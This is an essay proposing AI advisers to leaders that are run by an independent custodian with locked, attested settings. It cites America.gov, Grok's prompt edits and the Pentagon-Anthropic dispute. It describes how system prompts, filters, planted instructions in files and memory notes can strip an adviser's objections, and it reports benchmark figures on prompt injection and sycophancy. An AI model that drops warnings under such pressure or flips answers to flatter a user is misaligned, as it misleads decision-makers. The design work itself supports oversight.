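# AI advisers run by an independent custodian, with attested settings the principal cannot change

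## Why put an AI adviser beyond its user's control

A hosted adviser is an AI system that advises a leader, such as a minister, president or chief executive, under settings the leader cannot change. The leader is called the principal. An independent body, the custodian, runs the system and controls every change to it. The principal asks the questions, reads the answers and is free to ignore them. This arrangement is proposed because whoever controls an AI adviser can instruct, retrain or replace it until it stops objecting, and may be able to do so without anyone else noticing.

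### America.gov, September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about the federal government. According to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026), it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and runs on two commercial AI models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Reporters soon asked it who had won the 2020 presidential election, which Trump lost and has long claimed to have won. TheWrap reported that it first answered "Joseph R. Biden Jr. won the 2020 U.S. presidential election" and cited the National Archives' tally of 306 electoral votes to 232. The Associated Press reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert et al., 2026) that the answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The site now replied that it could not answer "political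 questions" when asked about the election result, Trump's impeachments or his felony convictions.

By the next day the chatbot was also refusing questions about budget policy. On launch day, a user had asked how many people would lose Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and other social services because of Trump's 2025 tax and spending law. The chatbot cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. A day later, according to The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*, it replied to the same question only that it gives no estimates of how legislation will change benefits.

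The change was inconsistent, though. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Axios reporter Lotz (2026) wrote that the chatbot refused to answer her at about 9:15 on the morning of 30 September. It also refused an editor in New Jersey, but still gave a colleague in Arkansas Biden's 306 votes. By the time her article came out that afternoon, she was again getting answers like those the chatbot gave at launch. Reports also differ on inflation. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale found the chatbot would no longer answer whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history. But according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, the chatbot answered with a flat "No" when Agence France-Presse (AFP) asked it the same day about the closely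 related claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

The White House neither confirmed nor denied that anyone had changed the settings. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reports that an official told Dale the site would continue to be updated to provide "the most accurate information from the federal government", and that the president and his administration had "been clear" about the 2020 election. An official gave AFP a similar statement "without elaborating", according to the AFP story that NDTV published as *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*.

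Three outlets nevertheless stated a cause as fact in their headlines. Raw Story and The New Republic used forms of the word "reprogram", and Fortune wrote that the White House had made the chatbot stop. The articles themselves claim less. Raw Story and Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the tool, and The New Republic wrote that "it appears" someone at the General Services Administration, which hosts the site, had tweaked it. The Associated Press article that Fortune ran names no cause, and ABC News ran the same text under a neutral headline, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). AFP called the matter unclear.

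Lotz examined the alternative explanations in the most detail. Someone may have edited the chatbot's standing instructions. But David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, pointed out that a model may by chance either answer or decline a question on the edge of what it treats as "too political", and that Gemini and Grok may handle such a question differently. He added that some users may have received stored answers, which the site can keep for up to two hours. Nobody outside could tell which explanation was right without details of how the site is set up. A deliberate edit could also have produced answers that varied from user to user if old answers stayed in storage, and whoever made the edit could have undone it by the afternoon. The General Services Administration did not immediately reply when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails.

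America.gov is a public information service. Nothing in the reports suggests that the president asks it for private advice, and none of its answers was an objection to a decision he had yet to make. The case is evidence only that an official AI system's answers can change within hours and that outsiders may have no way to learn why.

### What an obedient adviser is worth

In a hypothetical case, a finance minister wants approval for an emergency budget that would pay for a large subsidy with loans due within a year. The plan works only if lenders renew those loans at roughly today's interest rates. She asks her ministry's AI adviser for an assessment to put before the cabinet. The draft warns that if rates rise before the loans fall due, the state may be unable to afford the renewal. The minister has already promised the subsidy, believes the lenders will renew, and has heard this warning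 from officials she considers timid. If she controls the adviser, she can have the warning removed.

If a principal tells a perfectly obedient adviser to stop objecting to her plan, it will comply. This is a problem because advice improves a decision only where the principal would otherwise have decided worse. In those cases she is also likely to think the objection mistaken, because she is weighing it with the same judgment that produced the plan. She therefore tends to tell the adviser to stop objecting when its objections would be most useful.

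Turning off an adviser's objections for a few proposals can remove most of the useful ones. Suppose the minister sends the adviser 100 proposals a year, ten of them seriously flawed, and its objection rate (the share of seriously flawed cases in which it raises the flaw) is 80 percent, so it catches eight on average. She then turns objections off for the ten proposals she cares about most, seven of which are flawed. The adviser works as before on the other 90, but it now catches an average of only 2.4 flawed proposals, a loss of 5.6. Had she picked the ten at random, only one would have been flawed on average, and the expected loss would have been 0.8. The case for a hosted adviser rests on this difference, because hosting would preserve far fewer objections if principals silenced advisers without regard to whether their own plans were sound.

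A minister can overrule or dismiss a human adviser too, but at some political risk. Officials remember what they wrote and can resign or talk to a journalist, and a dismissal is itself news. Editing an AI adviser's instructions doesn't prompt a resignation. Hosting the adviser elsewhere is meant to restore some of that risk while leaving the decision with the minister, who can still read the warning and go ahead with the budget.

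All this assumes an adviser that objects in the first place. *AI for decision advice*, from the research organisation Forethought, examined that informally. Its author imagined important future situations in which people ask AI for advice, wrote the answers he hoped for, and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often went straight into a detailed analysis of the question as put, when he thought they should have asked whether the person had framed it well, or should involve more people or consider more options. For the finance minister, the most useful reply may be a question about why the loans have to be so short. Because the author judged the models against his own drafts, his finding is more an informed opinion than a measurement. It still matters to anyone setting up a hosted adviser, because locking the settings preserves an adviser's weaknesses as well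 as its candour.

### How a change can remove an objection

The model in such a system is a program that takes in text and computes a continuation, one small piece at a time, using numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it on a great deal of text, and then on examples of the answers they want, adjusting the weights as they go. Technicians at the ministry could train it further on past assessments that all end in approval, and it would probably mention refinancing risk less often. They could also replace it with another model. Retraining is the most laborious method here because it takes some skill and computing power, and it may also be the hardest for an outsider to recognise from a single answer.

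Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any question, takes a minute. A sentence telling the adviser that the cabinet has settled the financing and that it should advise only on delivery would remove the warning about as well as an outright ban on objections, and would look reasonable to anyone who came across it.

Filters are separate programs or rules that check incoming questions or outgoing answers and can replace an answer with stock text. If a filter treated the state's solvency as out of scope, the minister would get a polite refusal instead of the warning. The stock replies on America.gov are typical of a filter, though a system prompt can also produce them.

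Many advisers also look up documents before they answer, so changing those documents can remove the objection even if the model, its instructions and its filters stay the same. In *America.gov*, an essay on the new site, Moynihan found the chatbot basically reliable when he tried it, but expected it to become less so as the administration changes the government websites it draws on. His example was a question from the political scientist Dan Drezner on whether vaccines cause autism. The chatbot gave no useful response, which Moynihan attributed to the state of the public health agency's own pages under the current health secretary. The finance minister could similarly remove the central bank's debt forecast from the adviser's library. The minister could also alter the tools, the other programs an adviser can call on. A debt calculator that assumes generous growth, for example, will make most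 borrowing look safe.

Finally, memory consists of notes that the system keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. A note that the minister knows the refinancing argument and does not wish to hear it again works like a private system prompt. Deleting notes can also change how the adviser behaves. If someone clears them in May, the adviser will have no record in June that it warned her in March.

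These parts, together with the sampling settings that govern how much chance enters into each answer, make up the configuration, which is everything that shapes the answer apart from the question. Because answers vary by chance, a principal who keeps asking may eventually get the one she wants without tampering with the adviser. Suppose the adviser includes the warning nine times in ten, and the minister asks twenty times so that she can show the cabinet an answer without it. If the answers are independent, the probability that at least one omits the warning is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

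She can also slant the question, for example by leaving out when the loans fall due or asking only for the best arguments in the budget's favour. Lotz reported that even on America.gov, different wordings of the question about 2020 sometimes brought different responses. Or she can take the plan to other systems until one approves, which is known as adviser shopping. This requires no special access, as the chief executive of the games company Krafton showed when he turned to ChatGPT in a contract dispute.

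### The remedy in five parts

Each part of the proposed arrangement answers a different one of these moves.

1. A locked configuration answers the quiet edit. The custodian publishes a manifest, which lists the configuration's parts and gives a digest for each. A digest is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file, and it changes if the file changes. Nobody can then alter the weights, the system prompt or a filter without either following the agreed procedure or leaving a mismatch.
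2. An independent custodian answers the order from above. A lock does little if the minister can tell the technician who holds the key to open it.
3. Remote attestation answers substitution, where the manifest lists one model and the machine runs a more agreeable one. The hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and an outsider can check the signature.
4. A divergence audit answers drift. Auditors put the same test cases to the hosted adviser and to a reference model, whose configuration they know, and compare the answers statistically. They need this most for documents and memory, which have to change in normal use and where each single addition can look harmless.
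5. Rules on consulting other systems answer adviser shopping. If they also cover repeated questions to the hosted adviser, they answer the minister's twenty attempts.

The five parts depend on one another. Without attestation, the manifest is an unverified promise, and if no independent custodian controls the settings, attestation could prove only that the adviser is running the minister's own edits. None of them corrects a misleading question. The best protection against that is an adviser that asks about what the minister left out, which Forethought found current models do too rarely.

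With a manifest and attestation in place, the dispute over America.gov would have been much narrower. If the system prompt's digest had changed during Trump's speech, that would have pointed to an edit. If every digest had stayed the same, the main remaining explanations would have been chance, stored answers and differences between the two models. Digests alone would not have shown who ordered an edit or why, which is a reason to publish the text of the instructions and keep a record of each change. That record would have had many entries. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* reports that an official at the National Design Studio, the federal office behind the site, described it as constantly iterating.

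As of early October 2026, no government or company is publicly known to run an adviser with all five parts. Most of the evidence on whether such an arrangement would hold up under pressure therefore comes from human institutions that advise or check people in power.

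## Deciding what is locked, and publishing it

A custodian must first sort the settings into those the principal may change and those she may not. In most cases, it can decide by asking whether the finance minister could use a setting to make a serious warning disappear without changing the budget. If she could, the custodian should control that setting. The minister should control the rest, because she has information the adviser lacks and will soon stop reading its advice if her corrections have no effect.

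### Who may change each part

The minister supplies facts, files, tasks and format. She can upload the debt office's revised repayment schedule, ask for a comparison of two loan structures and demand a single page in French. If the custodian locks too much of this, the adviser will base its objections on last month's schedule, and she will be right to ignore them.

The instructions and facts that the principal supplies need limits, though. A request for one page "without the risk section" is a format instruction that deletes content, so format instructions should control only length, language and order, and every serious objection should still get at least a sentence. Something the principal states as fact may also be a hope. If she writes that the lenders have promised to renew, the adviser should attribute the promise to her and explain how its advice would change if they broke it.

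Nobody should edit the weights of a running adviser. The custodian may change the model only by replacing it with another complete release, after testing it. If the minister's staff could retrain the model, the other locks would protect very little. It is also a mistake to expect the system prompt to make up for a poor model. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok chatbot, wrote in July 2025 that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt. According to Maginative, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

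The custodian also has to lock the software and hardware that run the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists unannounced changes that can alter a model's answers, including compressing the weights to save money and routing requests to a misconfigured server. The paper notes that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded answers from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16 percent of requests to one model. A custodian that rents a model through a developer's online service can't rule out such changes.

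The custodian should also control the sampling settings. Minimizing randomness doesn't guarantee a stable answer, because a model's top candidates for the next piece of text can be nearly tied. Chauvin and colleagues easily found questions that produce such near-ties on most of the commercial services they tested. The custodian could instead draw five answers to each formal question and report every serious objection that appears in at least two. If each answer independently has a 90 percent chance of including the refinancing warning, the chance of losing it is 0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴, or about 0.05 percent. A minister who asked 20 times would then have less than a 1 percent chance of ever getting a report without the warning, compared with 88 percent if each report used a single answer. This takes five times the computing and adds slightly more noise, since an unfounded warning that appears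 in 20 percent of answers would be reported 26 percent of the time.

Filters have legitimate uses, such as keeping market-sensitive figures from staff without clearance. The custodian should control these filters. A filter should remove only the restricted figure and visibly mark the removal, not replace the whole answer.

The minister should be able to add to the adviser's tools and documents but not remove anything from them. She may run the debt calculator with her own growth forecast, provided the result appears beside one that uses the central bank's. She may fill a folder with her own papers, but she cannot change the core library, which holds the central bank's forecasts and the auditors' reports. The library's contents change daily, so the custodian locks the list of sources and the rule for adding documents, and logs each addition.

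The principal should be able to edit what the adviser remembers about her language and layout preferences. The adviser's past objections and her replies should go into a separate record from which nobody, including her and the custodian, can delete anything.

### How the principal can still steer the adviser

Even with all this in place, the minister's messages, files and stored notes reach the model as text, just as the custodian's instructions do. She can put the line about advising only on delivery in a message instead of the system prompt, and the model may still leave out the warning.

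Developers' main answer is to train models to rank instructions by their source. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual order as system instructions first, then the user's, then anything in a tool's output, such as a retrieved document. Models learn fewer than five levels, and it is unclear whether they can handle more. A custodian therefore shouldn't design separate ranks for its own rules, the minister's standing preferences, her messages, her files and her memory.

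The ranking of instructions protects only what the custodian writes down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, from defaults, which they can. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user can override by explicit instruction. If the custodian relied on the model's default candour, the minister could turn it off with an instruction. The custodian therefore has to write the duty to object into the system prompt, which ranks above the minister's instructions.

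*IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested how well models keep to the ranking. It ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 scenarios in which instructions of different rank conflicted. On average, the models followed the system instruction in 84.6 percent of its conflicts with a user's request. They did best on limits to topic and stance, at 93.8 percent. But they followed the system prompt only 68.7 percent of the time when it required them to retain specified details from a record and the user asked them to leave those details out, a request close to the one the minister would be making.

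Adding clauses to the system prompt, such as an instruction to ignore override attempts, raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 percent on a shared set of 99 scenarios. When the prompt also told the model to use a scripted refusal, compliance fell to 85 percent, although that score counts a response without the script as a failure even if the model kept the original rule. A custodian has reason to add such clauses but little reason to script replies.

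The choice of model mattered more. GPT 5.4 kept to the system prompt in 98.3 percent of conflicts and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4 percent. Models with closed weights averaged 88.7 percent and those with open weights 78.6 percent, a disadvantage for a custodian that wants to hold the weights and compute their digest itself. Such a custodian could still choose Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which reached 95.6 percent. Each test used a single user message, so the tests didn't measure whether a model keeps to its system prompt when a minister argues with it at length.

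The models are more vulnerable to instructions hidden in files. When a tool returned text containing a hidden instruction, they resisted it 69.6 percent of the time on average, and only 45.4 percent of the time when the instruction was to misreport the content. The users in those tests had not planted the instructions. A minister who deliberately uploads a memo containing one would want the model to follow it, and McCauley and colleagues did not test that case.

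Memory may be weaker still, partly because of where it is placed in the prompt. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that current assistants increasingly insert stored notes directly into the system context. In a hosted adviser built that way, a note that the minister has no patience for refinancing risk would have the same rank as the custodian's rules.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured how such notes affect a model's answers. They generated conversations in which a user voices a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on the same matter and counted how often an answer that had been right without any context changed to the user's error. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 5.7 percent of cases when it saw the whole conversation, and in 18.1 to 41.2 percent when it saw notes extracted by three commercial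 memory products. They attribute the higher rates to the extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. On science and medicine, the rates in the same comparison were only 2.6 to 3.7 percent, though in a further test one product reached 8.5 percent when the assistant in the conversation had supported the mistaken user. The benchmark has no policy questions, so the rate for a budget question is a guess.

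Other results vary by model and by how the researchers chose their cases. Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of 97 percent across 18 models, but they had searched for combinations of notes and questions that cause failure, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. It better reflects what someone could achieve by trying many notes until one worked. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students. When the models gave personal advice with a memory profile of the user, over-agreement rose by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

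The obvious remedy is to produce any assessment that goes to the cabinet in a fresh session, without the minister's chat history or preferences. She could still talk to the adviser as she likes in a working session. But if everything were cleared, the adviser would have no record that it warned her in March. Accurate notes also help, and in Bensal and colleagues' tests such notes turned 72 to 87 percent of initially wrong moral answers into right ones. The fresh session should therefore include the record of the adviser's objections and the minister's replies. The same experiments give some support for keeping both sides, since summaries that included the assistant's part cut the flip rate from 41 to 12.8 percent.

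### What the locked instructions should ask for

A system prompt that only tells the adviser to object would make it a nuisance. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), the exploratory note behind the comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, contains a fuller draft. It describes the AI as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". The adviser should often ask clarifying questions first, but if the user wants a recommendation and it has enough context, it should give one. When the user sees only two options, it should point out others. It may point out a likely bias, presenting it as one that anyone in that position might face. On unusually consequential decisions, it should ask whether the user ought to be deciding quickly, alone or with the information at hand. If it raises a matter the user didn't ask about, it should do so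 openly. When it disagrees, it should state its view and reason, then move on and help with the task unless that would cause serious harm.

The author tried the three chatbots on four invented requests. One came from the head of an AI company whose safety team wanted to pause development. He judged those answers "fairly bad", because they analysed the strategic situation at length and rarely questioned how the decision was being made. The answers to an executive dividing computing power between teams also had too much detail and too few questions, as though the attached document had distracted the models. The answers to a senator's aide choosing bills to promote were somewhat better. A couple of the chatbots mentioned the value of a pandemic preparedness bill that was unlikely to win votes, though only in passing. The answers to a product manager tired of his job were acceptable. The author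 spent a couple of days on this and calls his conclusions very tentative.

The draft tells the AI to drop a reframing that the user would find frustrating, and to raise new considerations in proportion to how receptive the user is likely to be. This weakness matters more in a hosted adviser than in a consumer chatbot. A minister who reacts angrily to warnings would hear fewer of them, without having changed any locked setting. The custodian could keep the rest of the text and replace those lines with something like: "Raise every serious flaw once, in plain words, however you expect the reader to take it. Then do the task."

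### What developers publish, and what happened with Grok

Developers already publish some of this material. xAI began releasing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, and TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* listed xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies, among those checked, to do so. Anthropic also publishes a constitution that describes at length the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. OpenAI publishes its *Model Spec* (2025), whose main part consists of direct instructions to the model, with commentary for human readers set apart.

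These documents set out intentions, and OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. The Spec also covers only the model, not product features such as memory and custom instructions. In it, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, a commitment that would suit a custodian well. But the promise applies to OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, so it wouldn't bind a ministry that wrote its own system prompt for an OpenAI model.

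xAI started publishing prompts because of a scandal. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The company found that someone had changed the prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic, in breach of its policies, according to its statement in IT-Online. It had blamed an unauthorised change in February as well, The Decoder (2025) noted. xAI already had a review process for prompts in May, and whoever made the edit got around it. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported, the company promised to post its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks against unreviewed edits and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

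Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Publication did some good here, because Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, could point to a public change made over the 4 July weekend that told the chatbot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI gave a different explanation, stating that an update elsewhere in the code had brought back deprecated instructions on the night of 7 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that these stayed live for 16 hours. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI removed the code and posted the new system prompt on GitHub.

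If xAI's account is right, Grok spent those hours running instructions that its developer had retired. Someone reading the prompts on GitHub could not have known this, because a published file does not show what the live system has loaded. Showing that requires remote attestation. Publishing the prompt also does not reveal the rest of the configuration. The Decoder pointed out that xAI had disclosed little about Grok's training, and that the newly released Grok 4 was searching for Musk's posts when people asked it about abortion or immigration.

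### Publishing a digest in place of a secret text

Some instructions can't be public. The finance minister's adviser may need to know which reserve figures would move markets if they leaked. The custodian can put such material in a secret annex and publish only its digest. An inspector with clearance who later receives the annex can recompute the digest and compare it with the published one to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

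The custodian should add a long random number to the annex before computing the digest, and keep both the number and the text secret. Otherwise outsiders could find the text by guessing. Suppose a trader suspects that the annex is one standard sentence containing a reserve threshold, in whole millions up to 100,000. He can compute the digests of all 100,000 versions on a laptop in about a second and see which one matches the published digest. If the custodian has added a 256-bit random number, the trader would have to guess that too, which is infeasible.

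When an annex is secret, the public loses the ability to judge its text. An annex that told the adviser never to question the state's solvency would have a digest as stable as any other annex's. If the digest changes, outsiders can tell that the text has changed, but not whether someone corrected a comma or reversed a rule. The custodian can limit the loss by publishing the annex's subject, length, expiry date and reason for secrecy, and by naming the people who have read it. The public part of the prompt should also state that the annex may restrict what the adviser reveals but never what it may object to, and that the public text prevails if the two conflict. An inspector still has to confirm that the annex complies.

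### Changing the configuration

The periods below are illustrations that would suit a ministry with one main budget a year. An ordinary change would go through five steps.

1. The custodian publishes the old and new versions side by side, with the reason for the change and the name of whoever asked for it.
2. It runs both versions on the same test cases and publishes the objection rate of each.
3. Thirty days pass, during which anyone may comment.
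4. Someone other than the minister approves or rejects the change.
5. The custodian publishes the new manifest and adds it to a permanent log. Decisions already before the adviser stay with the old version.

The rule on pending decisions may be a stronger safeguard than the notice period, because a minister is most likely to want a change when a particular plan is in trouble, and the rule would make the change come too late to affect that plan.

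Thirty days is too long to wait when the adviser is malfunctioning, as Grok was in July 2025. In an emergency the custodian may act at once, but only by switching off a part or restoring an earlier approved version, so that nobody can use the emergency to write new instructions. If neither measure is enough, the custodian must suspend the adviser. It publishes any repair within a day, and the repair lapses after 14 days unless the custodian has started the ordinary procedure for it. Grok malfunctioned because old instructions returned, so the log should mark versions that nobody may restore. Switching off a part can also remove a warning, for instance if someone wrongly declares the central bank's forecasts faulty in budget week, so every answer should carry a notice while a repair is in force.

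Each configuration also needs an expiry date, perhaps after a year, to force a review. If the review is late, the adviser should keep running with a visible note that it is overdue. If the adviser stopped instead, anyone able to delay the review could silence it.

Model retirement is harder because the custodian may not control when it happens. A developer can withdraw a model from its online service, so the custodian needs either open weights or a contract that lets it keep a copy. The old and new models should answer the same real questions for 60 days. During that time, the minister should receive the old model's answers, and the auditors should receive both sets. The custodian then seals the old weights and stores them with the rest of the configuration, so that an inquiry two years later could submit the budget to the same adviser again.

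### A manifest for the finance minister's adviser

The manifest for this hypothetical adviser could fit on a page. The digests in it are invented and shortened.

| Part | What is running | Who may change it | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One named open-weight release, uncompressed | Nobody edits; custodian replaces the whole release | 4b1e…90c7 |
| Serving software | Version 5.2 on one named type of processor | Custodian | e07a…3d15 |
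| System prompt | Public rules on advising, 900 words | Custodian | 91cf…a6b2 |
| Secret annex | Handling of reserve figures, 400 words | Custodian; inspectors may read it | c83d…07fe |
| Sampling | Five answers; reports objections found in two or more | Custodian | 2a96…e411 |
| Filter | Cuts restricted figures and marks each cut | Custodian | 7d50…b98c |
| Debt calculator | Central bank growth forecast as base case | Custodian; minister may add scenarios | f2e4…16da |
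| Core library | Central bank, debt office and audit documents | Custodian, from listed sources | New digest daily |
| Minister's folder | Her own papers | Minister | Private log |
| Preferences | Language, length and layout | Minister | None |
| Objection record | Past objections and her replies | Minister may add replies; nobody deletes | New digest daily |

Below the table would stand the version number, the date it took effect, the review date and any emergency repair in force.

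Suppose that a week before the cabinet meets, the minister asks the custodian to replace the central bank's growth forecast with a more optimistic one from her own ministry. The custodian publishes the request, but the change can't take effect for 30 days and won't apply to this budget in any case. Meanwhile, she can enter her forecast as a scenario. The cabinet then sees the results of both forecasts side by side. The state can afford to renew the loans at a higher rate only under hers, and she has to argue for it.

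## Choosing who runs the adviser

The manifest gives the custodian control over nearly every setting, so a minister who wants a more agreeable adviser may find it easiest to arrange for a custodian who will provide one. Five questions help in judging a candidate for custodian: whether the principal can dismiss or punish it, whether it gains when the principal is pleased, whether it can keep the principal's secrets, whether it has the staff and computers to run a large model, and whom it answers to.

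No candidate does well on all five criteria. Most companies with the necessary staff and computers want the government as a customer. The bodies that can most safely displease a minister, such as courts, have little experience running AI systems.

### The developer as custodian

The developer knows the model best and already has the machines to run it. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US Defense Department is the nearest published example of a developer keeping control of settings that a powerful client might want to change. The agreement covers classified work in general, so advising commanders is at most one of its uses.

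OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out terms under which the models run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field. OpenAI runs what it calls the safety stack, which includes classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into allowed and forbidden. It can update these classifiers at its own discretion. Engineers with security clearances help the Department use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

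OpenAI would therefore do well on skill, hardware and secrecy. How firmly the agreement binds the Department is less clear, because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. These permit use "for all lawful purposes". They forbid the system to direct autonomous weapons on its own wherever law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, and the Department writes that policy. OpenAI states that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so a looser policy adopted later would not loosen the contract's limits. But the published excerpts cite a dated version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. On 2 March OpenAI announced added language against domestic surveillance of Americans, but it covers only intentional use.

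Outsiders can't check the system either. OpenAI writes that running it in the cloud lets the company "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but OpenAI is a party to the contract. In the announcement, OpenAI mentions no outside auditor or published configuration, and it doesn't explain whether the cleared researchers see individual requests or can stop one. The only remedy it names for a breach is ending the contract. With a hosted adviser, that might suit a minister who broke the rules to escape a warning, because it would also remove the adviser.

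The agreement's red lines limit what the Department may do with the model, whereas the rules for a hosted adviser have to protect the content of its answers. The published terms would not stop the Department from instructing the model to leave out objections, or OpenAI from supplying a more compliant model. OpenAI's freedom to update the safety stack at any time helps it respond to new kinds of misuse, but the same freedom would let a custodian change settings that are supposed to be locked.

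### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied the same department on nearly opposite terms. The Department had used Anthropic's Claude Gov models through partners' platforms since March 2025. Once a model was in place, Anthropic could not see the Department's questions, alter the model or switch it off. These facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans by contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

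In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, and repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

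The Department held that it must be free to use the models for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier's terms of service should not determine how the armed forces fight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later gave practical reasons too, saying that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that it had suggested officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions.

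On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both designations.

The California district court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models, and argued mainly that it could not trust a company that had grown hostile to it in the press. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. It also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract the day after the designation, writing "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

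On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. It ruled on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, whereas the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority held that the Act requires no malice. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court concluded the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain the Department's operations even if the company had no access afterwards.

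The Department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The D.C. Circuit found this fear reasonable, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In the California ruling's milder account of what is probably the same episode, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dissenting D.C. Circuit judge would have required malicious intent.

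The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear it. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely. The California court's injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force.

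For anyone choosing a custodian, the speed of the government's reaction matters more than the eventual judgment. The federal personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed it about a week later. A developer that hosted a minister's adviser could lose the job just as fast. It could also lose unrelated business, since Hegseth's order covered everything military contractors bought from Anthropic. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company gave evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can stand up to a government, but other developers have now seen how much business that can put at risk.

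The appeals ruling is a further problem for any private custodian in the United States. A custodian's job is to refuse the principal certain changes, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling covers suppliers who limit functions that the government believes it needs. The custodian could argue that its adviser doesn't stop anyone from doing anything, whereas Anthropic's terms ruled out two kinds of operation, but that argument is untested. A public body set up by statute would probably be safer, since it wouldn't depend on a procurement contract.

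### Where the custodian gets a model

The custodian can run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or a closed one, whose developer keeps the weights private. If the custodian has a copy of an open-weight model and a suitable licence, it can keep running the model even if the developer shuts down or has a dispute with the government.

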